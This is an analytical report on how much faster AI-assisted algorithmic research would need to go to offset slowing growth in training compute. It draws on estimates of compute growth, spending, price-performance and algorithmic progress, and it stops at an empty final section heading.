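# How much faster AI research must go to offset slower growth in computing power

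## Effective compute and what a research speedup means

To train a large AI model, a computer works through text and other data, slightly adjusting the billions of numbers inside the model at each step to improve its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts it at roughly 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which followed less than three years later. The institute found that training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year across notable models between 2010 and May 2024, and by a factor of 4.2 a year for the largest models after 2018.

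Models also improve because researchers find methods that need less arithmetic. Suppose a developer needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model, and a new method then reaches the same result with 3 × 10²⁴. A developer that wants the best model it can get will probably still use all 9 × 10²⁴ operations with the new method. The resulting model would be as good as one trained with the old method on 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That last number is the new model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, measured against a fixed older set of algorithms.

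Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 and only about 1,000 two years later, which is roughly a factor of three a year. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, since the term as used here also covers gains from better training data, which Epoch AI's newsletter argues may account for most of the progress.

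### Why log growth rates add

If training compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, because there are four times as many operations and each achieves as much as three did before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure, more than tenfold a year, for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

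Growth factors are awkward to compare, though, and it is easy to go wrong over what "twice as fast" means. Logarithms help with both. The log growth rate of a quantity is the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor, and because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the rates for compute and algorithms simply add:

ln 4 + ln 3 = 1.39 + 1.10 = 2.49 (2.485 before rounding), which is ln 12.

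On these round figures, compute supplies 56% of the growth and algorithms supply 44%. Going twice as fast means doubling the log growth rate, so that one year brings the growth that previously took two. This squares the annual growth factor rather than doubling it. At double speed, effective compute would grow 144-fold a year (12 × 12) and algorithms would improve ninefold (3 × 3).

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the same sum for a concrete measure of capability. Their measure is the time horizon, developed by the research organization METR: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. They write the time horizon as Y = F(AC), where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is some smooth function. Taking logs and differentiating gives

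log growth of Y = (sensitivity of log Y to log C) × (log growth of C + log growth of A).

In the second bracket, compute and algorithms appear only as a sum, so a developer that loses 0.5 of log growth in compute can offset the loss with an extra 0.5 in algorithms. If the product AC stays on its old path, so does Y, whatever the shape of F.

The claim that doubling the log growth rate of effective compute doubles the pace of capability does depend on the shape of F, because it requires the sensitivity to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. A single linear slope between log compute and log time horizon, shared by every family and benchmark, explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each family-benchmark pair its own starting level.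 The fit held over roughly four orders of magnitude, though it was somewhat worse at the top. With only two families and 30 data points, this is decent but limited support for constant sensitivity, and Whitfill and colleagues read it the same way.

### The question

The number of operations in a training run depends on how much the developer spends on hardware and on price-performance, the number of operations each dollar of hardware buys. Compute can grow much faster than price-performance while spending rises steeply, but only as fast as price-performance once spending is flat. A developer can also run the same chips for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs had lengthened by 20% a year since 2010, but it doubts that many will exceed a year, because a developer in the middle of a very long run cannot adopt better methods discovered in the meantime. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1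 model in 72 days, so extending such a run to a full year would multiply its compute by about five, a gain that could be made only once. That gain equals about 14 months of progress at fourfold annual growth in compute (own calculation).

If compute growth falls from fourfold a year toward the rate at which price-performance improves, algorithms must improve faster to keep effective compute growing twelvefold a year. The algorithmic multiplier is the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by its rate before AI assistance mattered. Threefold progress a year is a multiplier of one, and ninefold is a multiplier of two. The required multiplier is the value that keeps effective compute on its prior trend after compute growth slows. With the round figures above, it cannot exceed 2.26, the value if compute stopped growing altogether (own calculation: 2.485 ÷ 1.099).

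### Three quantities called a speedup

"Speedup" can refer to labor uplift, to the algorithmic multiplier or to the overall speedup of AI progress, and their values differ considerably in the same situation. So a multiplier of around two may sound modest next to the claims AI companies' staff make about their own productivity.

Labor uplift is the factor by which researchers without AI would have to work faster to match what they achieve with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a productivity figure that the AI developer Anthropic had published for its model Mythos Preview, illustrates this with a trade. At an uplift of four, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in exchange for its technical staff doing all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four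 times as many people would be worth much less than this speedup.

Most easily measured quantities are different from the research speedup. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Asking people how long their current work would have taken without AI has a subtler problem, which METR (2026) illustrates with a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

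The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%, while the new day's work would previously have taken twelve hours, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, because the engineer takes on some of the extra pull requests only because they now take less time. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the gain is 41% (own calculation). The gap widens as AI gets better. In METR's second example, a pull request falls from five hours to one, and the gains become 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. An engineer who correctly reports that today's work would have taken three times as long is then only 2.24 times as productive.

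Labor uplift raises the algorithmic multiplier less than proportionally, because finding better methods also takes experiment compute, the computing power a developer uses to test research ideas, apart from its main training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the dependence as mutual, since researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and there would be no experiments worth running without researchers. If researchers work faster with the same chips, they therefore spend more of their time waiting for results.

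Researchers often estimate this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula from economics that raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Redwood Research uses labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If labor speeds up fourfold and experiment compute stays as it would otherwise have been, algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. The labor exponent is a judgment, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, which gives a multiplier between 1.5 and 2.6 (own calculation). For algorithms to improve four times as fast, the developer would also need to multiply its experiment compute by four.

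The overall speedup is how many times faster capabilities improve, counting compute and algorithms together. Faster research doesn't directly affect the progress that comes from bigger training runs. So while training compute stays on its old trend, the overall speedup is a weighted average of the algorithmic multiplier and one. Redwood Research gives algorithms two-thirds of the weight, so a fourfold uplift for researchers, which gives an algorithmic multiplier of 2.15, produces an overall speedup of about 1.75.

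That weight is open to dispute. Epoch AI, using data up to May 2024, found nearly the reverse, attributing about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to greater scale. The weight affects how large an algorithmic speedup one infers from an observed speedup in capabilities. For capabilities to improve twice as fast with compute growth unchanged, the algorithmic multiplier has to be 2.5 if the weight on algorithms is two-thirds, 3.3 if it is the 44% implied by fourfold compute and threefold algorithms, and 4 if it is one-third (own calculation: one plus the reciprocal of the weight).

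Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backward in this way. The starting point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Cotra puts the matching algorithmic multiplier at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are both uncertain. If labor and experiment compute are treated as equally important, the labor uplift is the square of the multiplier, or between 4 and 9.

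Both calculations assume that training compute keeps growing as fast as before. If that growth slows, the overall speedup falls further below the algorithmic multiplier. The required multiplier is the algorithmic multiplier that gives an overall speedup of one. Researchers then improve algorithms perhaps twice as fast as before, but models improve no faster.

### Limits of effective compute as a measure

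Effective compute measures how capable a trained model is. It does not measure how cheaply the model runs, how many copies a company can afford to operate, or how much useful work people get out of them. It also depends on which test of capability is used. One popular test is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A breakthrough in reinforcement learning would therefore not increase effective compute as measured by pretraining loss.

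The gain from a new algorithm may depend on how much compute a run uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), where the new algorithm performs as well with C/f(C) operations as the old one does with C. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design where only part of the model works on each input, is worth a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If gains vary with run size in this way, a rate such as "threefold a year" applies only to runs of a particular size.

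Some algorithmic advances may not be equivalent to any amount of extra compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such advances can enable qualitatively new capabilities as well as make existing ones cheaper. If an old method levels off below the new result, no amount of compute will let it catch up. Even without such a ceiling, the comparison soon becomes hypothetical. If compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, effective compute grows by a factor of about three million in six years, while the largest real run grows by a factor of about 4,100. Matching that run with the old algorithms would take a run 729 times larger than any actually carried out (own calculation).

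*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two readings of algorithmic progress: less compute for the same capability, and more capability for the same compute. The two usually go together, but distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can achieve the first without the second. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled language model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, which looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. But someone had to train the teacher first, and distillation gives a developer at the frontier no way to surpass the best model it already has. When a slowdown in compute threatens progress at the frontier, only methods that get more capability out of the largest possible training run can offset it.

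## How far compute growth could fall

The size of a developer's largest training run depends on spending, price-performance, run length and the share of the developer's chips used for the run. The log growth rates of these four factors add up to the log growth rate of training compute.

### The four factors and their growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, and the performance a dollar buys is rising 1.49-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that compute is growing 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold estimate.

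The cost of a run is the product of the other three factors. Epoch AI found that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The share of chips in the largest run is the hardest factor to observe because developers rarely disclose it, but its growth can be roughly estimated by dividing the growth in run cost by the growth in spending and run length. Using OpenAI's spending growth, the result is 3.5 ÷ (3 × 1.4) = 0.83, so the share would have shrunk by about a sixth each year.

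| Factor | Yearly growth | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute (OpenAI) | 3 | 1.10 |
| Price-performance | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| Run length | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Share of chips in the largest run (inferred) | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Training compute | 5.2 | 1.65 |

The table is this report's own calculation, and its rates come from different periods and sets of companies. The share in particular could easily be wrong; using Anthropic's spending growth, it would be 0.63. Still, nothing here suggests that developers have been devoting a growing share of their chips to their largest runs.

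An older breakdown by Epoch AI splits compute growth since 2018 into hardware factors instead of spending. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Performance per dollar grew more slowly than chip speed because faster chips also cost more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance.

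### What has to end

How long a run can usefully last depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Suppose that a model has to be ready at a fixed date T, and that the developer trains for L years with the chips and methods available at the start. Its effective compute is then proportional to

L × e^(g(T − L)),

where g is the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency plus that of price-performance. This is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.35, g is 1.40 and the best run lasts 8.6 months (own calculation). Epoch AI gives the same median, with an interval of 6 to 14 months, and expects the longest runs to reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. If run length alone stopped growing, a fourfold rate would fall to about 2.9 (own calculation: 4 ÷ 1.4).

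The formula also implies that making up for lost compute with faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best training run, which would itself reduce training compute. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the best run would last only 4.8 months. This would cut training compute by 44%, equivalent to losing about five months of growth at fourfold a year (own calculation). The loss happens once, and developers can reduce it by adding new chips or adopting some new methods partway through a run.

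The largest run cannot use more than 100% of a developer's chips, and in practice its share must stay well below that because the developer also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments.

Spending can grow for longer, but much more slowly than it does now. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $40 billion a year. If that grew fourfold each year, it would reach $640 billion in 2028 and $2.6 trillion in 2029. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would grow to $1.35 trillion in 2029 if it tripled each year (own calculations). Together, the two companies would then be spending about four times as much as the whole industry's capital spending on AI in 2026, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)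 expects to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

### What remains when spending is flat

Once the other three factors stop growing, only price-performance is left. It supplies about a quarter of the current log growth (0.40 of 1.65).

Estimates of how fast price-performance improves differ. The figure of 1.49 comes from Epoch AI's analysis of chips sold between 2023 and 2025, adjusted for inflation, and has a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as most spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimated trend is unreliable because it covers only three years and includes this one large jump. It also uses peak performance from specification sheets and the price of the chip alone, without the server or the building. The older estimate of 1.35, which Epoch AI used in its work on run length,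 has an interval of 1.25 to 1.47. The calculations below use 1.39, which lies between the two estimates and inside both intervals.

Even growth by a factor of 1.39 per year could be too high an estimate if spending stagnated, because chip sales fund much of the research into better chips. On the other hand, chipmakers might have to cut their margins. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays something closer to manufacturing cost while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. A developer that gained this full 2.5-fold improvement would get a one-time gain equal to 2.8 years of growth at the 1.39 rate (own calculation).

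### When the slowdown could come

The extrapolations above suggest that three- to fourfold spending growth will end in about 2028 or 2029, unless AI starts to earn a noticeable fraction of world output. OpenAI's plans already imply a slight slowdown. The company expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI interprets this as perhaps 12 gigawatts, which would mean their electrical power grows 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips keep getting more efficient at the recent pace, computing power would then grow about 3.35-fold a year instead of fourfold (own calculation).

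Investors do not seem to be limiting compute growth yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By May 2026 that revenue had passed $47 billion, so it has recently grown faster than Anthropic's compute bill. But the lenders relied heavily on other companies' credit. Of the $34.5 billion lent for Google's chips, $30 billion is backed by Broadcom, which supplies them. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5% interest, while the largest backed portion pays 5.75%. The large cloud companies are also running out of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

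Physical supply may slow compute growth before a lack of money does. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the industry that supplies them has been growing, which they can do only by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI used a combined share of 20% of the world's AI compute as an illustration in May 2026. If the two companies start from that share and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they reach half of the total in mid-2029. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds capacity additions have grown since 2024, they reach half in spring 2028 (own calculations). Google, Meta and xAI want much of the other half, so from then on the leading developers can grow only about as fast as the industry does.

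Epoch AI also expects a slowdown because bigger projects take longer to build. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data center takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Since investors want returns before they commit to the next step, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. On 2025 trends, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with these delays Epoch AI expected it around 2035. The later date implies that spending grows about 1.5-fold a year and compute between 2.1- and 2.3-fold, once price-performance is included (own calculation). So far, though, spending growth has sped up. The 2025 trend was 2.2-fold a year, and OpenAI's spending was due to triple in 2026.

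However, construction plans show a pause in the growth of the largest data centers. The computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In Epoch AI's list of known projects, no site passes the July 2026 record of 1.1 million H100 equivalents until October 2027, and the record reaches 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of about 2.2-fold a year from July 2026 to January 2028 (own calculation). This is only weak evidence that training compute will grow more slowly, because developers can announce new sites or spread a training run over several sites.

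### Three slowdown paths

Later calculations use three paths, each starting from fourfold growth.

On the industry-pace path, compute grows 2.2-fold a year. This assumes that the leading developers can grow no faster than the industry, that the large cloud companies keep raising capital spending by 70% a year, and that price-performance improves by 30% a year (1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2). With the newer price-performance figure, compute would grow 2.5-fold a year. The path could start in 2028 or 2029, but it cannot last very long either. Capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, growing by 70% a year, would reach $4.9 trillion in 2029 and $8.4 trillion in 2030 (own calculation).

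On the flat-spending path, compute grows by a factor of 1.39 a year from around 2029. At that rate, compute would take 25 years to grow as much as it would in six years on the old trend (own calculation).

On the gradual path, the yearly growth factor falls by the same proportion each year, from 4 in 2027 to 3.24 in 2028, then 2.62, 2.12, 1.72 and, in 2032, 1.39. This path is probably the most realistic of the three, since the limits on run length, supply and spending are unlikely to take effect in the same year. The constant rate of decline is a simplifying assumption, not a forecast.

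| Path | Yearly growth | Log growth rate | Growth in compute over the first five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 4 | 1.386 | 1,024-fold |
| Industry pace | 2.2 | 0.788 | 52-fold |
| Gradual | 3.24 falling to 1.39 | 1.175 falling to 0.329 | 43-fold |
| Flat spending | 1.39 | 0.329 | 5.2-fold |

(By coincidence, the log growth rate of the old trend also rounds to 1.39.)

### Buffers

A slowdown in spending may not affect training runs immediately. Chips last for several years, so a developer that owns its chips and keeps spending the same amount still adds to its stock. Suppose its spending on chips had been tripling each year, price-performance improves 1.39-fold a year, and it retires no chips. If spending then goes flat, the computing power of its stock still grows 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third (own calculation). For a developer that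 rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the protection from a slowdown depends on how fast rents for older chips fall.

The developer can also move chips from other work into training. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years after total compute slowed. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the share used for training has to grow 1.8-fold a year to keep training compute growing fourfold. Tripling the share would therefore sustain fourfold growth for 1.8 years, or for about one year if total compute grows only 1.39-fold a year (own calculation). This leaves fewer chips for customers and for experiments, and fewer experiments slow algorithmic progress.

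### How solid is the fourfold rate?

In December 2026, Anthropic released information that makes the old trend less certain. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, also quotes the remark that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

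GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from there, it would have reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations three years later, at least 13 times the compute of most 2026 Claude models. A model released in spring 2026 with 10²⁶ operations implies growth of only 1.7-fold a year since GPT-4 (own calculations).

The trend describes the largest training runs, not typical ones, so this doesn't refute it. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training compute grew almost exactly fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 (own calculation). Growth since then is much less clear, and Epoch AI warns that it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of frontier models, points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's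 largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Nesov nonetheless lowered several estimates. For a training run that Anthropic has delayed to January 2027, Nesov now guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations instead of 6 × 10²⁷, partly because the new guess assumes higher numerical precision, at which a chip performs fewer operations per second. If that model came out in mid-2027 and were the largest by then, training compute would have grown about 1.7-fold a year since Grok 4 (own calculation). This figure rests on one outsider's guess about one company, but it would mean that growth in training compute had slowed well before growth in spending did.

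The disclosure also suggests that the buffer is larger than it looked. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had at least a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% utilization, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days (own calculation). The chips are spread across many sites and mostly used for other work, so no developer could easily use them all for one run. Even so, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take only about 8% of a year's capacity.

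The size of the problem depends heavily on the starting rate. A fall from fourfold growth to 1.39 removes 1.06 from the log growth rate, while a fall from 1.7 to 1.39 removes only 0.20 (own calculation). If frontier training compute has been growing at the lower starting rate, algorithms have less lost growth to offset, because they already account for most of the progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent improvement in the company's models to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even without much larger training runs.

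## How fast algorithms improve, and how much of that depends on scale

A modest speedup can make up for a given loss of compute growth if algorithms already improve tenfold a year, but the speedup has to be much larger if they improve only twofold. Published estimates include both rates. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter collected estimates for pretraining whose error bars together run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its writer, Anson Ho, is also the first author of two of the studies described below.

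### Estimates from loss

To estimate algorithmic progress from past models, a researcher needs each model's release date, its training compute and a measure of its capability. Developers often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the datasets are small.

The standard older estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who measured capability by pretraining loss and fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports their finding that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months. This is a 2.83-fold reduction a year, usually rounded to threefold, and about 22,000-fold in total.

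The statistical model assumes that all labs' methods are equally good at any one date, though they clearly differ. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, for example, the model may overestimate how much compute contributed and underestimate how much the methods did. Parker Whitfill argued that this kind of error could make the estimated rate of progress too high or too low, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower. Ho, who made the estimate, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If the ninefold reduction applies to the log growth rate, the factor of 2.83 falls to 1.12 (own calculation).

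### Estimates from benchmarks

The second study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses a capability score instead of loss. It combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same test, because other models and tests link their results.

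Ho and colleagues then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the capability gained from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's open models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. To achieve the same rise with compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much each year.

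Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives a factor of four a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to drop it. Each family has only four models, so the central estimate depends on just twelve, and the full range is 1 to 50.

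A second estimate from the same data uses the models with the highest b at each date, rather than the most capable ones. These include small models that get a lot out of little compute. By this estimate, algorithmic progress was about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

### Catching up and pushing ahead

The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, finds the models that reached a given capability level with less compute than any model before them. It then fits a line through these models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. Across many levels, using models from 2023 to 2025, the median decline was 16-fold a year. An average that weights the levels subjectively gives 60-fold. The paper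 forecasts a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

This doesn't mean that the best models improve this fast at constant compute. A developer catching up can rely on distillation, which does not help at the frontier. The starting points also tend to be high in compute, because the first developer to reach a capability usually cares more about getting there than about saving compute. In addition, each line runs through only a few models. Ho found that this method occasionally gives absurd results, such as 30,000-fold progress a year.

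Ho still thinks algorithms probably improve severalfold a year, partly because different methods agree on it. One method, which needs hardly any statistics, compares two OpenAI models. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Given the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, this is a two- to fivefold improvement a year. Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than most pretraining figures because it includes post-training, the later stages such as reinforcement learning, which existing estimates don't fully capture.

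| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Compute for a given loss | 2.83 | 1.04 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Algorithms of the most capable models | 6 | 1.79 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Best algorithms at any capability | 9 | 2.20 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All of training | 10 | 2.30 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up | 16 | 2.77 |
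| MIRI, weighted mean | Catching up | 60 | 4.09 |

The sixfold rate is the best measured rate in the table for studying a slowdown at the frontier, because it follows the most capable models and includes some of the effect of reasoning models, which the 2024 estimate misses. But it is much less precise than it looks in the table, and a threefold rate is well within its uncertainty range.

### AI assistance in recent figures

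If the baseline already includes some speedup from AI, the required multiplier will look too small. But very old data will make it look too large, because they leave out reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that switching to these models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

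The benchmark data show a possible acceleration in April 2024, when the yearly improvement of the most capable models rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units, a factor of 1.95. This could be noise, because the detection method Ho and colleagues used also found an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none. If the acceleration was real, AI assistance is unlikely to have caused it, because AI agents could not yet do much useful research.

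AI assistance is harder to rule out for 2026. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found a break in February 2026. Before the break, the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's published loss curve also ends with a large drop, for an unreleased model from November 2026.

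This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because larger pretraining runs also reduce loss, and a plot of loss against time cannot separate their effect from that of better algorithms. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the trend on other text may differ.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains a similar speedup in Anthropic's benchmark results. The blogger points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, as one would expect if they began large-scale training of reasoning models at different times. This explanation seems plausible for benchmark scores, but it explains the faster fall in pretraining loss poorly, because developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins. The safest baseline therefore seems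 to be one taken from data that end in 2025 or earlier.

### Gains that grow with scale

All the estimates above assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, tests this assumption by training small models with old and new methods.

In one set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half of the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, together with the gain from the Transformer itself, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before 2017, but the measured improvement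 was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain estimated in 2024.

They then trained each design at a range of sizes. Every model has a minimum loss that it cannot go below, because text is never fully predictable. The part of the loss above this minimum fell in proportion to

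- compute^−0.093 for the modern Transformer,
- compute^−0.089 for a Transformer with older components,
- compute^−0.067 for the LSTM.

Ten times as much compute reduces this excess loss by 19% for the modern Transformer and by 14% for the LSTM (own calculation). The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as the target loss gets lower. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach the lowest loss compared. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

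Another gain that depends on scale comes from better dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. A rule from 2020 put most additional compute into larger models, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases model size and training text in the same proportion. The two rules do about equally well in runs of the size used to derive the older one, but the newer rule does better in large runs.

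At about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla rule and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in log terms. The older estimate of a 22,000-fold gain works out to 2.5-fold a year over the same eleven years, not 2.83 (own calculation), so the gap between the two estimates is a little smaller than the yearly rates suggest.

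### Why these gains shrink when compute stops growing

Suppose a developer trains the same modern design every year and changes only the size of the training run, which grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. The design's algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a recent Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a measured rate of algorithmic progress means little unless we know which older algorithm was used for comparison.

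The apparent gain of 63% comes entirely from growth in compute. The gain would be 31% if compute grew 2.2-fold a year, as on the industry-pace path, 12% if it grew 1.39-fold, as on the flat-spending path, and zero if it stayed constant (own calculation, assuming that the gain is a fixed power of compute).

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, where Davidson works, uses an earlier version of Gundlach's results to estimate how much efficiency would have improved between 2017 and 2025 for a developer whose training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

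A slowdown could also make good methods harder to find. A method that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small test, and developers with little compute may never try it at a larger scale. But Forethought points out that such methods could also make progress faster than one would expect from the past. Today's runs are far larger than those of 2017, and researchers may have found only a small part of what works at this size. How much they can test depends on how much compute they have for experiments.

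### How strong the evidence is

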